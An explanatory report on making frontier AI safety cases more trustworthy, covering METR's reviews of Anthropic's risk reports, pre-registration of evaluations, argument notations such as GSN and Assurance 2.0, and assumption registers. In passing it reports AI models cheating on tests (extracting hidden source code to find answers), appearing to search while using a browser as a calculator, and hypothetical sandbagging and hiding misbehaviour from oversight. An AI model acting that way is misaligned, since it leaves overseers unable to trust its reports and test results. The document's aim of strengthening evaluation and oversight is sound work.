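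Access did not prevent every mistake. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 had limited capabilities. It said none of the 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that this overstated the result. Three participants had first answered that such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible, and METR wrote that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

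In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 negative answers and one missing. METR learned this from Anthropic during its next review. In March, it had repeated the company's mistake while criticising how Anthropic presented the survey.

The form itself had a larger flaw. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Even 16 such answers would not have shown that the risk was very low.

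METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had seen only the company's original evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research since its release. METR would also have been less confident in its March review if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. A record of public use is reasonable evidence about a model that people are already using, but it does not exist when a company is deciding whether to release one.

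Reviews also become outdated as new models appear. METR's May review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic had already published a separate risk document on 7 April. Three days later, the changelog in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) recorded a correction about red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. The reviewers' workload is not shrinking either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the company's August report at 186 pages, almost all of it meaningfully new.

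METR could say more about the models than the reviewers of the DeepMind case, who judged only whether the case justified its conclusion. METR combined its own tests with private information and gave an opinion on the risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all three times, but three reviews are too few to show whether it agreed because cooperation made it more lenient or because the models really did pose little risk.

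Cooperation also gave Anthropic some control over what METR could publish. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and in 2026 Anthropic could veto a review altogether. METR wants to limit that power to redacting sensitive information. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the 2026 reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one was never published. But outsiders cannot check the issues that METR dropped or downgraded because of private correspondence.

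## Registering safety evaluations before they are run

Most reviewers see only the results that a developer chose to report, although METR could question Anthropic about its tests. If the developer ran several tests and afterwards picked one to report, a reviewer can check that test thoroughly and still be misled about the model. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this by having the developer fix a test's design, scoring rule and pass threshold before running it, and deposit them where it cannot change them unnoticed.

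### Ten set-ups and one clean result

Suppose a model is dangerous, and its developer can test it in ten set-ups with different prompts, tools and time limits. In each one, the model has an independent 20 per cent chance of looking safe. If the developer chooses one set-up beforehand, the chance that the model looks safe is 20 per cent. If the developer can run all ten and report any one, the chance of having at least one safe-looking result is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent.

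This assumes that the ten results are independent. Real set-ups use the same model and often the same prompts, so their results tend to agree. If all ten always agreed, choosing among them would gain the developer nothing, and the chance would stay at 20 per cent. If the results formed five independent pairs, and the two results in each pair always agreed, the chance would be 67 per cent.

A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety when the developer can choose which set-up to report. Suppose a safe model looks safe in any one set-up 95 per cent of the time, a dangerous model does so 20 per cent of the time, and a reviewer starts out thinking the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. After a clean result from a set-up fixed beforehand, the reviewer should put the chance of danger at about 17 per cent. After a clean result picked from ten set-ups, the chance is 47 per cent, barely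 below the 50 per cent the reviewer started with. If the model were dangerous, a developer who had to report all ten results would on average show eight alarming ones.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Engineers look for bugs when a result surprises them, and a team that expects its model to be safe is surprised only by alarming results. If a broken tool produced an alarming result, the team finds it, repairs it and runs the test again, but it doesn't look for a broken tool behind a reassuring result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar repair. The company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on a set of puzzle games, and tripled them by changing two settings in the software around the model. The repair was legitimate, but a developer would have less reason to question a low score on a test of dangerous abilities,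 because that score would support releasing the model.

Companies have already gained from selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Tests with private versions on the real ranking showed that a company could gain even if its versions were identical.

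### One model, several figures

In 2026 two organisations published very different figures for the same model. Both disclosed all the figures, so neither reported selectively, but the gaps show how much a less open tester could have changed the reported result by choosing which figures to publish.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three estimates of the model's time horizon.

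| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR already had a standard rule, so readers know that it did not choose 11.3 hours because the figure was convenient. But counting cheating as failure may understate a model's abilities, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. A developer arguing that its model lacks a dangerous ability would prefer the lowest figure, and METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. A registration could state that a test is inconclusive if the model cheats in more than a given share of attempts.

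The second example comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation, which runs the puzzle-game benchmark, tested the model in two harnesses, which are programs that pass tasks to a model and carry out its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, where the model has to decide which notes to keep as it plays. It scored 99.9 per cent in a harness that uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize published results for 12 combinations of harness and reasoning effort, ranging from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent, and will label both harnesses on its leaderboard.

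People who repeat a figure can drop its label. OpenAI put the 99.9 per cent figure in the opening of its launch announcement. News reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had also made the mismatched comparison.

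OpenAI wanted a high score, but a developer trying to show that GPT-6 Astra was too weak to be dangerous could have quoted 17.5 per cent just as truthfully.

### A biology trial with a registered endpoint

Registration is most useful when a study's results support more than one interpretation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. The study randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks with non-hazardous materials.

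The researchers had said they would judge the trial by its primary endpoint, whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). Because so few had finished, the researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. This estimate is post hoc, meaning that they decided on the analysis after seeing results, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models may therefore have made no difference, or more than doubled the chance of success.

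Someone who wanted to reassure the public could quote the primary endpoint, while a critic could quote the 1.4 figure or the cell culture result among people who attended nearly every session. In that group, 80 per cent succeeded at the task with language models and 63 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. The registration shows which result the researchers had committed to beforehand.

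Hong and colleagues registered their trial in two stages. They deposited the design on AsPredicted, a public registry, before the participants started. They deposited the detailed statistical plan after the trial had begun but before unblinding, when the analysts still did not know which participants had used language models. They also declared several changes. For example, they replaced the planned significance test with one suited to small numbers. After the trial, but before unblinding, they cut the pass mark for the virus task to a fifth of its original level, which had not allowed for the small amounts of material they had supplied. The blinding made it hard to choose such changes to favour one group.

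Registering the endpoint did not make it informative. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The post-hoc estimate, though uncertain, may well be the better guide to how much the models helped. Both results concern models from mid-2025.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

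Medicine has the longest experience with registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8 per cent). All of the later research teams had registered their trial before publishing the results, and none of the earlier teams had.

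Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Medical care had improved, which makes a further benefit harder to show, and the institute had become more closely involved in its trials. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If those teams had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the later trials could have reported success, which is not far from the earlier rate. The 8 per cent may not be typical. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28 per cent) favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

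Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared them for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and found discrepancies in 58. Researchers had added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, and had left out many that they had planned to report. These were failures to declare changes, since all five journals endorsed a standard that lets researchers change outcomes if they say so and give reasons.

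Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one they received. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, less than half of the 16 hours that the review team in the earlier example needed to test one claim. Comparing plans with results therefore takes little of a reviewer's time.

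Bem's published psychology experiments seemed to show that people can see into the future. *Study preregistration* recounts how critics blamed practices that let researchers make choices after seeing the results, such as running many analyses and selecting data. Many mainstream studies used similar methods, so the criticism applied to them too.

One response was the registered report. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and, if it approves, commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the researchers can then make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, though they may add exploratory analyses. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of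 the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers. Part of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt.

The gap is smaller in studies that also count papers whose authors deposited a plan but had no such agreement with a journal. *Preregistration in practice* cites two of these, with success rates of 64 per cent against 79 and 48 against 66. This suggests that depositing a plan lowers the success rate less than having outsiders approve it and promise to publish, although the samples differ in other ways too. Registered reports do not seem to be lower in quality. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers judged 29 registered reports more rigorous than 57 ordinary papers and no less novel.

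Whole studies can also go unpublished. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98 per cent of positive antidepressant trials are published, but only 48 per cent of negative ones. A registry that lists every trial at least lets readers see that the unpublished ones exist.

These findings apply only partly to AI safety tests. Medical researchers usually hope to find an effect, whereas a developer testing for danger usually hopes to find none. Registration limits the choice of results in both fields, but a test too weak to detect anything will give a clean result even if the developer follows the registered plan exactly. The biology trial was weak by accident. The registration for a safety test should state the smallest danger the test could detect.

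### Registration in AI evaluation so far

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Gringras pre-registered the paper's own comparison of six models on four safety benchmarks, which produced 60,112 scored results, and listed 29 points at which a researcher could make a different choice. Some of these choices affected the results substantially. Switching the same questions from multiple choice to open answers changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points on several benchmarks. Scoring refusals by keyword would have changed four of five findings, reversing some.

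Gringras also had to correct the plan because the questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, turned out not to measure it. He added a replacement test in an addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison unrelated to safety.

Researchers at OpenAI have registered predictions about one of the company's own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often it would misbehave in use. One of their three registered hypotheses was that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but the results did not support it. Their worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search.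 They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Without the registration, Williams and colleagues could have dropped the failed comparison and reported only the ones that went well. They froze the forecasts before looking at the data on actual use, but the forecasts included a software update made after the model's release, so they were not quite the ones OpenAI could have used when it decided to release it.

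Two papers propose wider use of registration. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the categories of harm, the rates a test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds checks on the questions and scoring code before the run, a record of the expected result, and a statement of which deviations are acceptable. No developer in these examples registered a test of dangerous abilities with an outsider and then used the result to decide on a release.

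### What a registration for a safety test has to fix

The table below applies registration to the earlier example of a language model that may be able to break into company networks. The entries are invented except for the figure of 149 networks, which is the number needed to support a claim of "at most 2 per cent", as shown earlier.

| Item | What the developer writes down | What it could otherwise do |
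|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version proposed for release, tested with its safeguards off | Test an earlier, weaker version |
| Elicitation (the prompts, tools and extra training used to draw out what the model can do) | The final prompts and tools, and 200 hours of work on improving them beforehand | Stop improving the prompts once the model fails |
| Harness | The software and its settings, including memory and reasoning effort | Report whichever harness gives the lower score |
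| Attempts | Ten attempts per network, eight hours each; one success counts as entry | Report only the first hour |
| Scoring | The scoring script, and rules for cheating, crashes and refusals | Decide doubtful cases after seeing the total |
| Threshold | The claim fails if the model enters any of 149 networks | Describe three entries as "rare" |
| Stopping rule | Run all 149 networks once, whatever happens | Stop after a clean stretch |
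| List of runs | Every run of this test, including abandoned ones, with reasons | Leave out the runs that went badly |

The stopping rule can matter as much as the threshold. A model that can enter 14 per cent of networks has about a 5 per cent chance of entering none in a set of 20. If the developer can start again with a fresh set whenever the model gets in, up to five sets in all, the chance of getting a set with no entries rises to 22 per cent.

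The list of runs has to include those made before the deposit. Nobody can run a large medical trial in secret and then register it, but an AI developer can run a test overnight. It could try all ten set-ups privately, register the one that gave a clean result, and repeat it. The registration would look sound, but the chance of a clean result could still be close to 89 per cent.

Reviewers can make it harder for a developer to try out an evaluation privately before registering it. An auditor could compare the list of runs with the developer's computing records. The developer could also deposit the plan before it finishes training, when there is no final model to test, or an outsider could choose the set-up. Fresh test questions alone are not enough, because a harness that understates the model's abilities will probably do so on new questions too.

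### Who holds the plan, and how to report changes

A public registry is enough for a plan with no secrets, and both Hong and Gringras used one. For a test of dangerous abilities, a regulator, government institute or auditor could hold the full plan and publish only its date and hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash alone. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of self-improving AI agents, hashed its predictions and analysis code before each round, checked the hashes at the end and released the files.

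A developer could abuse this by depositing ten plans and later revealing only the one that worked. The holder should therefore number the deposits and require the developer to account for each one. None of the AI registrations described above uses such a holder yet, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with verification authorities. This is meant to catch forbidden research, but the same authorities could hold test plans. The paper also suggests automating the process to make it faster than review by ethics boards and drug regulators.

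Plans will need to change, because software breaks and testers discover mistakes. The developer should leave the original plan in place and add a dated note for each change, saying what it changed, why, and which results it had already seen. The results already seen are the easiest detail to omit. *Masked Erosion* includes this detail, stating that two amendments were frozen after related outcomes had been seen. The safety case can then show the planned and actual tests side by side.

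If a reviewer finds an undeclared change to a registered evaluation, the result should count as exploratory and lose most of its weight. Unless the law requires developers to disclose their tests, discounting the result may be the only penalty available.

### Objections to registration

A journal-style review of every plan would be too slow for a model that changes weekly, but a developer can keep one plan for a series of models and update only the version, provided that it deposits any better prompts or tools before the next run. The test material is harder to reuse, because developers learn from it. The plan in *Aegix Pulse* (2026) treats cases that the team has already examined as diagnostic only. Once the team has seen the formal test set, it cannot use the set to tune a later version and then present it again as independent evidence. A developer with frequent releases would therefore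 need a reserve of unused tasks, which could be expensive.

A fixed plan can leave testers free to look for dangers that nobody expected, because it only has to restrict what the developer can offer as reassurance. If the model breaks into a network during an unregistered experiment, that is still evidence of danger and belongs in the safety case. A failed attempt also goes on the list of runs, but it is weak evidence of safety. A developer who must list every run may avoid experiments that could embarrass it. The plan can partly offset this by committing the developer to a minimum number of hours of exploratory testing.

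Vague registrations are a more serious problem. A plan to "assess cyber abilities with suitable tools" would allow all ten set-ups. To check whether a plan is specific enough, the holder could give two people outside the team the plan and the same raw logs from a trial run, and ask each to decide whether the model passed. If they disagree, the plan is too vague. Depositing the scoring script would prevent many of these disagreements.

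Published plans can also leak test content. A developer could train a model on the questions, or the model could find them online, and GPT-5.6 Sol has already looked for hidden answers. But most of what a critic needs to know is not sensitive, so the number of tasks and attempts, the threshold and the stopping rule can be public while the holder keeps the prompts and tasks secret. Outsiders then have to trust the holder to confirm that the secret part matched the test the developer ran.

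## Laying out claims, arguments and evidence in a fixed format

Even when a developer registers a test and reports it faithfully, readers may not be able to tell which safety claim the result supports. In ordinary prose, an engineer can state the claim in one chapter and the result in another without writing down the reasoning that connects them. A fixed format requires the developer to label each part of the argument and show how they connect.

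Engineers originally wrote safety arguments as free text, and *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) points out that nothing guaranteed that the text would be clear. Graphical notations were a response to this. The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the consultancy Adelard developed the main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

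### One argument in both notations

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has now run its larger test, and the language model entered none of 149 simulated company networks. The table shows a short argument from that result in each notation.

| Part of the argument | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can enter at most 2 per cent of well-defended company networks." | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
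| "'Well-defended' means built to the specification in Appendix C." | Context (rounded box) | Text inside the claim |
| "We argue from a test on simulated networks." | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| "Companies will not let us attack their live networks." | Justification (oval marked J) | Text inside the argument |
| "The simulated networks are no harder to enter than real ones." | Assumption (oval marked A) | Claim with nothing beneath it |
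| "The model can enter at most 2 per cent of the simulated networks." | Goal | Claim |
| "Report on the test of 149 networks" | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
| "The testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would." | Goal with a hollow diamond beneath it | Claim with nothing beneath it |

In the GSN diagram, solid arrows run from the top goal to the strategy, from the strategy to the two lower goals, and from the goal about simulated networks to the test report. Hollow arrows connect the top goal to its context, and the strategy to its assumption and justification. The diamond means the developer has not yet supported the goal about the testers.

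The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), requires each goal to state a single proposition and forbids a goal from supporting itself through a loop. An assumption is "intentionally unsubstantiated" and applies to everything beneath the box it is attached to, so authors do not repeat it lower down. A reviewer who receives only the lower half of a large diagram may therefore miss an assumption on which all of it depends.

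CAE has fewer symbols than GSN. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, context goes inside the claim and assumptions have no shape of their own. The last row of the table and the assumption about simulated networks would look alike, although the developer intends to support only one of them, so a developer using CAE should label them. Those who find GSN too elaborate can also use a claim tree, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes as a simplified version of GSN.

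Neither notation requires developers to write out their reasoning. In GSN, a goal can link directly to evidence. Adelard treats the argument box as optional and permits a direct link if the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well. The cyberattack template that Feakins and colleagues criticised therefore does not break Adelard's rules just by leaving out the argument, but the reasoning behind a claim of no risk is not straightforward.

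### What Assurance 2.0 adds

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes that each step in such arguments be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are all true, the larger one must be true. In current practice, the smaller claims often make the larger one likely without guaranteeing it.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a software test is sound. It rests on three smaller claims: the method of judging the results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the testers used the actual software. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could make the test unsound, so Bloomfield and Rushby add a side-claim that nothing else could, which the developer has to support with evidence.

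In the network argument, the side-claim would be that the test can mislead only if the simulated networks are too hard or the testers are not good enough. A reviewer could object that the model might deliberately do badly on the test. The developer would then have to show that the model did not, or admit a gap in the argument. If a developer cannot yet complete a step, a software tool can insert a side-claim reading "something missing here", which stays in the case as a reminder.

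Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence can tell the claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is:

weight = (P(result if claim true) − P(result if claim false)) ÷ (P(result if claim true) + P(result if claim false))

A weight near 1 means strong evidence for the claim, a weight near 0 means weak evidence, and a negative weight means evidence against it. Suppose the model's true success rate is either 1 per cent, as the developer believes, or 14 per cent. Failing on 20 networks out of 20 has a weight of 0.89, because a model with a 14 per cent success rate would rarely fail on all of them. If the alternative is 3 per cent instead, the weight drops to 0.20, though failing on all 149 networks would raise it to 0.91.

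They mostly advise against calculating such figures and prefer grades such as low, medium and high, as the reviewers of the DeepMind case later used. Even an informal check can expose weak evidence. In their example, the developer validated the method of judging results on the previous version of the software, but the requirements had since changed, so they give that evidence a weight of zero. When an AI developer relies on tests of an earlier model, reviewers could ask whether those tests still apply.

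Assurance 2.0 also makes recorded doubts, called defeaters, part of the case. For example, the evidence may be inadequate, or other evidence may contradict the claim. The developer has to answer each doubt or consciously accept it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple way to track progress, in which 8|10 means that the developer has resolved eight of ten doubts. Trivial and fatal doubts count equally, so a developer could improve the score by recording doubts that are easy to answer.

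This extra rigour takes work because every side-claim needs its own support. Bloomfield and Rushby expect it also to save some effort by discouraging authors from adding evidence "just in case". Few practitioners seem to use the method. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that at most two of 19 practitioners in a recent study named it as a way of gaining confidence. The paper applies Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, but leaves open whether its probability estimates are worth the effort.

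### A template for a claim that can be tested

A well-drawn diagram can still contain vague claims. The template below has seven fields, filled in for the invented model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 2.1 of the model, working alone, with its safeguards off |
| Property | Ability to gain administrator control of a company network |
| Threshold | At most 2 per cent of networks |
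| Environment | Networks built to the specification in Appendix C, with ten attempts at each and eight hours per attempt |
| Duration | 12 months from release |
| Confidence | 95 per cent, from a test on 149 networks with no entries |
| What would refute it | Seven or more entries when outside testers repeat the test on 149 new networks within the 12 months |

If the true rate were 2 per cent, seven or more entries would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so that result would be good grounds for rejecting the claim. One to six entries would neither prove nor refute the claim, and the developer could not rely on it without further testing.

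The test can also fail a model that is well within the limit. A model with a true entry rate of 1 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through all 149 networks without an entry. A developer who expects occasional entries should plan a larger test that allows for some, and set the number allowed before running it.

The 95 per cent figure accounts only for chance in which networks the developer tested. The developer has to state separately its assumptions that nobody will find better prompts later, such as in month nine, and that real networks are no easier to enter than simulated ones. Any help the model gives amateurs also needs its own claim, because this one is about the model working alone.

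In CAE, all seven entries can go inside the claim. In GSN, the goal should stay short, with the details in context boxes, because the standard's guidance lists the "essay in the box" as a common error.

### Whether a notation helps readers

There is little evidence that a notation helps people understand a safety case or find its flaws. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* says that the main benefit organisations have experienced with GSN is better comprehension. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says that GSN can also improve debate and help people agree faster. It illustrates this with a diagram that might prompt a reader to ask whether the safety levels assigned to two protection systems suit the hazards.

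This evidence consists of users' experience and an illustration, with no number of participants, count of flaws found or effect size. It also cannot separate the effect of the notation from the effect of thinking harder about the argument while drawing it. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. Such wide use shows that engineers can work with GSN, but not that it helps reviewers find more faults.

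A useful experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same safety case with the same planted fault, as a diagram for one group and as well-organised prose for the other. If 40 per cent of reviewers find the fault in prose and 60 per cent find it in the diagram, the researchers would need about 97 reviewers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few people are qualified to review safety cases, so that many would be hard to recruit, but planting several faults would reduce the number needed. The researchers should also ask reviewers how sure they are, since a diagram might make them more confident without making them more accurate.

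### Should a regulator require one notation?

The main worry about diagrams is overconfidence, which Kelly, one of GSN's developers, warned about as the "illusion of pictures". People can also treat a compulsory format as a form to fill in, as Haddon-Cave found with routine military cases. Feakins and colleagues, who use GSN, object to a proposal to turn AI safety arguments into hard standards because they think a safety case has to fit its system and change with it.

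ONR tells its inspectors that they "should not insist upon the use of any specific approach or notation", but it does expect a clear trail from claims to evidence. Nuclear inspectors can enforce this by asking questions and refusing to accept a case. An outside reviewer of a frontier AI model may get only one document and no answers to questions, so the layout matters more.

A common format would also make cases easier to compare. A reviewer could place two companies' claims about cyberattacks side by side and see, for example, that one covers three months and the other a year. The reviewer could also compare a company's new case with its previous one and go straight to the changes.

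Software can do some of the checking, such as finding loops, claims with nothing beneath them and references to missing reports. SCSC has published a way to convert GSN into a shared data format in which every assumption becomes a claim labelled "assumed", so a reviewer could list all the assumptions with one search. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses logic programming to analyse the meaning of Assurance 2.0 cases, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores automatic review of GSN cases by language models. But *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to explaining automated verdicts or detecting bias in them. A structural check would also miss any assumption that the author didn't label.

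These benefits do not depend on diagrams. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) cites Holloway's description of five text-based notations. A regulator could therefore require numbered claims, labelled assumptions and a link to each piece of evidence, and let developers decide whether to draw diagrams. This would keep most of what makes cases easy to compare and search, without rewarding impressive diagrams.

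### What the 2026 papers criticise and propose

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case criticised its departures from CAE, but Feakins and colleagues, writing in March 2026, have a more basic complaint about the focus on release. They point out that careful engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft engine safe, rather than passing tests at the end. Tests such as firing birds into the engine are only one part of the argument.

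Researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails if AI developers leave out the methods those industries use. They also object to writing a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. None of the work they cite on frontier AI safety cases had gone through formal peer review.

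One proposal is for the developer to start with the hazards. It removes each hazard if possible, reduces the likelihood or severity of harm if not, and records the remaining risk for a named owner to accept or reject. For example, a developer cannot remove everything relevant to chemical or biological weapons from its training data, but it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add further safeguards because that training is imperfect. The owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as the model flattering its users more.

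Feakins and colleagues set out an example safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and below it are two hazardous events: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that deceptively appears to share its developers' aims. The argument for each covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various systems, so the example shows how to arrange a case but doesn't show that any particular model is safe. A developer using this structure would have to name a model version and supply its own results.

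*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August, argues that a good safety case is less reliable evidence than it used to be that the people who wrote it understood the system. With shorter schedules and AI-generated documents, a case can look coherent even if nobody understands it.

The paper proposes that decision-makers write a small safety case about themselves, with the top claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". They would have to show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise four things: the decision, how they framed it, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and devised tests for its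 decision-makers. The researchers have not yet tried the tests on anyone, so they do not know whether a manager could pass by memorising the answers.

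## Keeping a register of the assumptions the case depends on

A fixed format lets a reviewer pull every labelled assumption out of a safety case with one search. In a large case the search might return 500, and the labels don't show which of them matter. An assumption register is a short list of the assumptions that the case's conclusion depends on. For each one, the developer writes down why it believes the assumption, who is responsible for it and what would show that it had failed. The developer keeps the list up to date for as long as anyone relies on the case.

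### Telling load-bearing assumptions from harmless ones

The test is to suppose that an assumption is false and work out which claims the developer would have to withdraw. In the example of the language model and the 149 simulated networks, the developer assumes that the clocks on the test machines were accurate. If the clocks were wrong by a minute, the model had slightly more or less than eight hours for each attempt, and the developer can keep every claim. The developer also assumes that the simulated networks are no harder to enter than real ones. If they are harder, the developer has to withdraw its claim about real networks, and therefore also its top claim about catastrophic attacks.

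An assumption can be doubtful without the case depending on it. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought that a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 answers, might make the model reliable at hour-long software tasks. Even so, METR did not think this would be strong evidence of a sabotage risk, because the set-up would be impractical and the model would still fall far short of the ability that sabotage requires.

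The same test picks out the most important proposition in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company makes eight numbered claims about misalignment. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Several later claims assume this, because they rest on the argument that Anthropic has seen no sign of a certain kind of misalignment, so there is probably little of it. If a model could hide its misbehaviour, the lack of signs would be much weaker evidence. Part of Claim 8 would still hold, because the argument that few people have a motive to make a model misaligned on purpose does not depend on what the model can hide.

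### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND, an American research institution, developed the method for the US Army, which wanted to plan up to 30 years ahead and could no longer extrapolate from the Cold War. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) called an assumption important if negating it would significantly change the organisation's plans. In a later book of the same name, Dewar replaced "important" with "load-bearing".

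A subject can be important even when the assumption about it is not. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces and spent heavily on preparing to do so. But it would have operated the same way without allies, so Dewar and colleagues did not count the assumption as important. They did count the assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective, because the plan was seriously flawed without it.

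They found 23 assumptions behind the Army's plan, eight of which the planners had not stated. In a published sample of nine, only the unstated ones were arguably important. The sample is small and illustrative, but it suggests that a developer who copies only the labelled assumptions out of its safety case may miss some of the most important ones.

The planners next ask which load-bearing assumptions could plausibly fail during the period the plan covers. For each one, they define a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening. A shaping action makes failure less likely, and a hedging action prepares the organisation for it. In Dewar's example, someone with a dinner date has an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.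 An AI developer could take a shaping action by spending longer on its test prompts, and a hedging action by building a switch that turns off the model's network tools.

The evidence that the method works comes mainly from the people who developed it. Dewar writes that a typical exercise finds one or two unstated load-bearing assumptions, and concedes that nobody can directly count the surprises the method prevents. In late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans seemed to depend on the economic boom continuing. The market fell before the company had finished considering a downturn, so it was less surprised but still not entirely prepared.

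### Three entries for the network case

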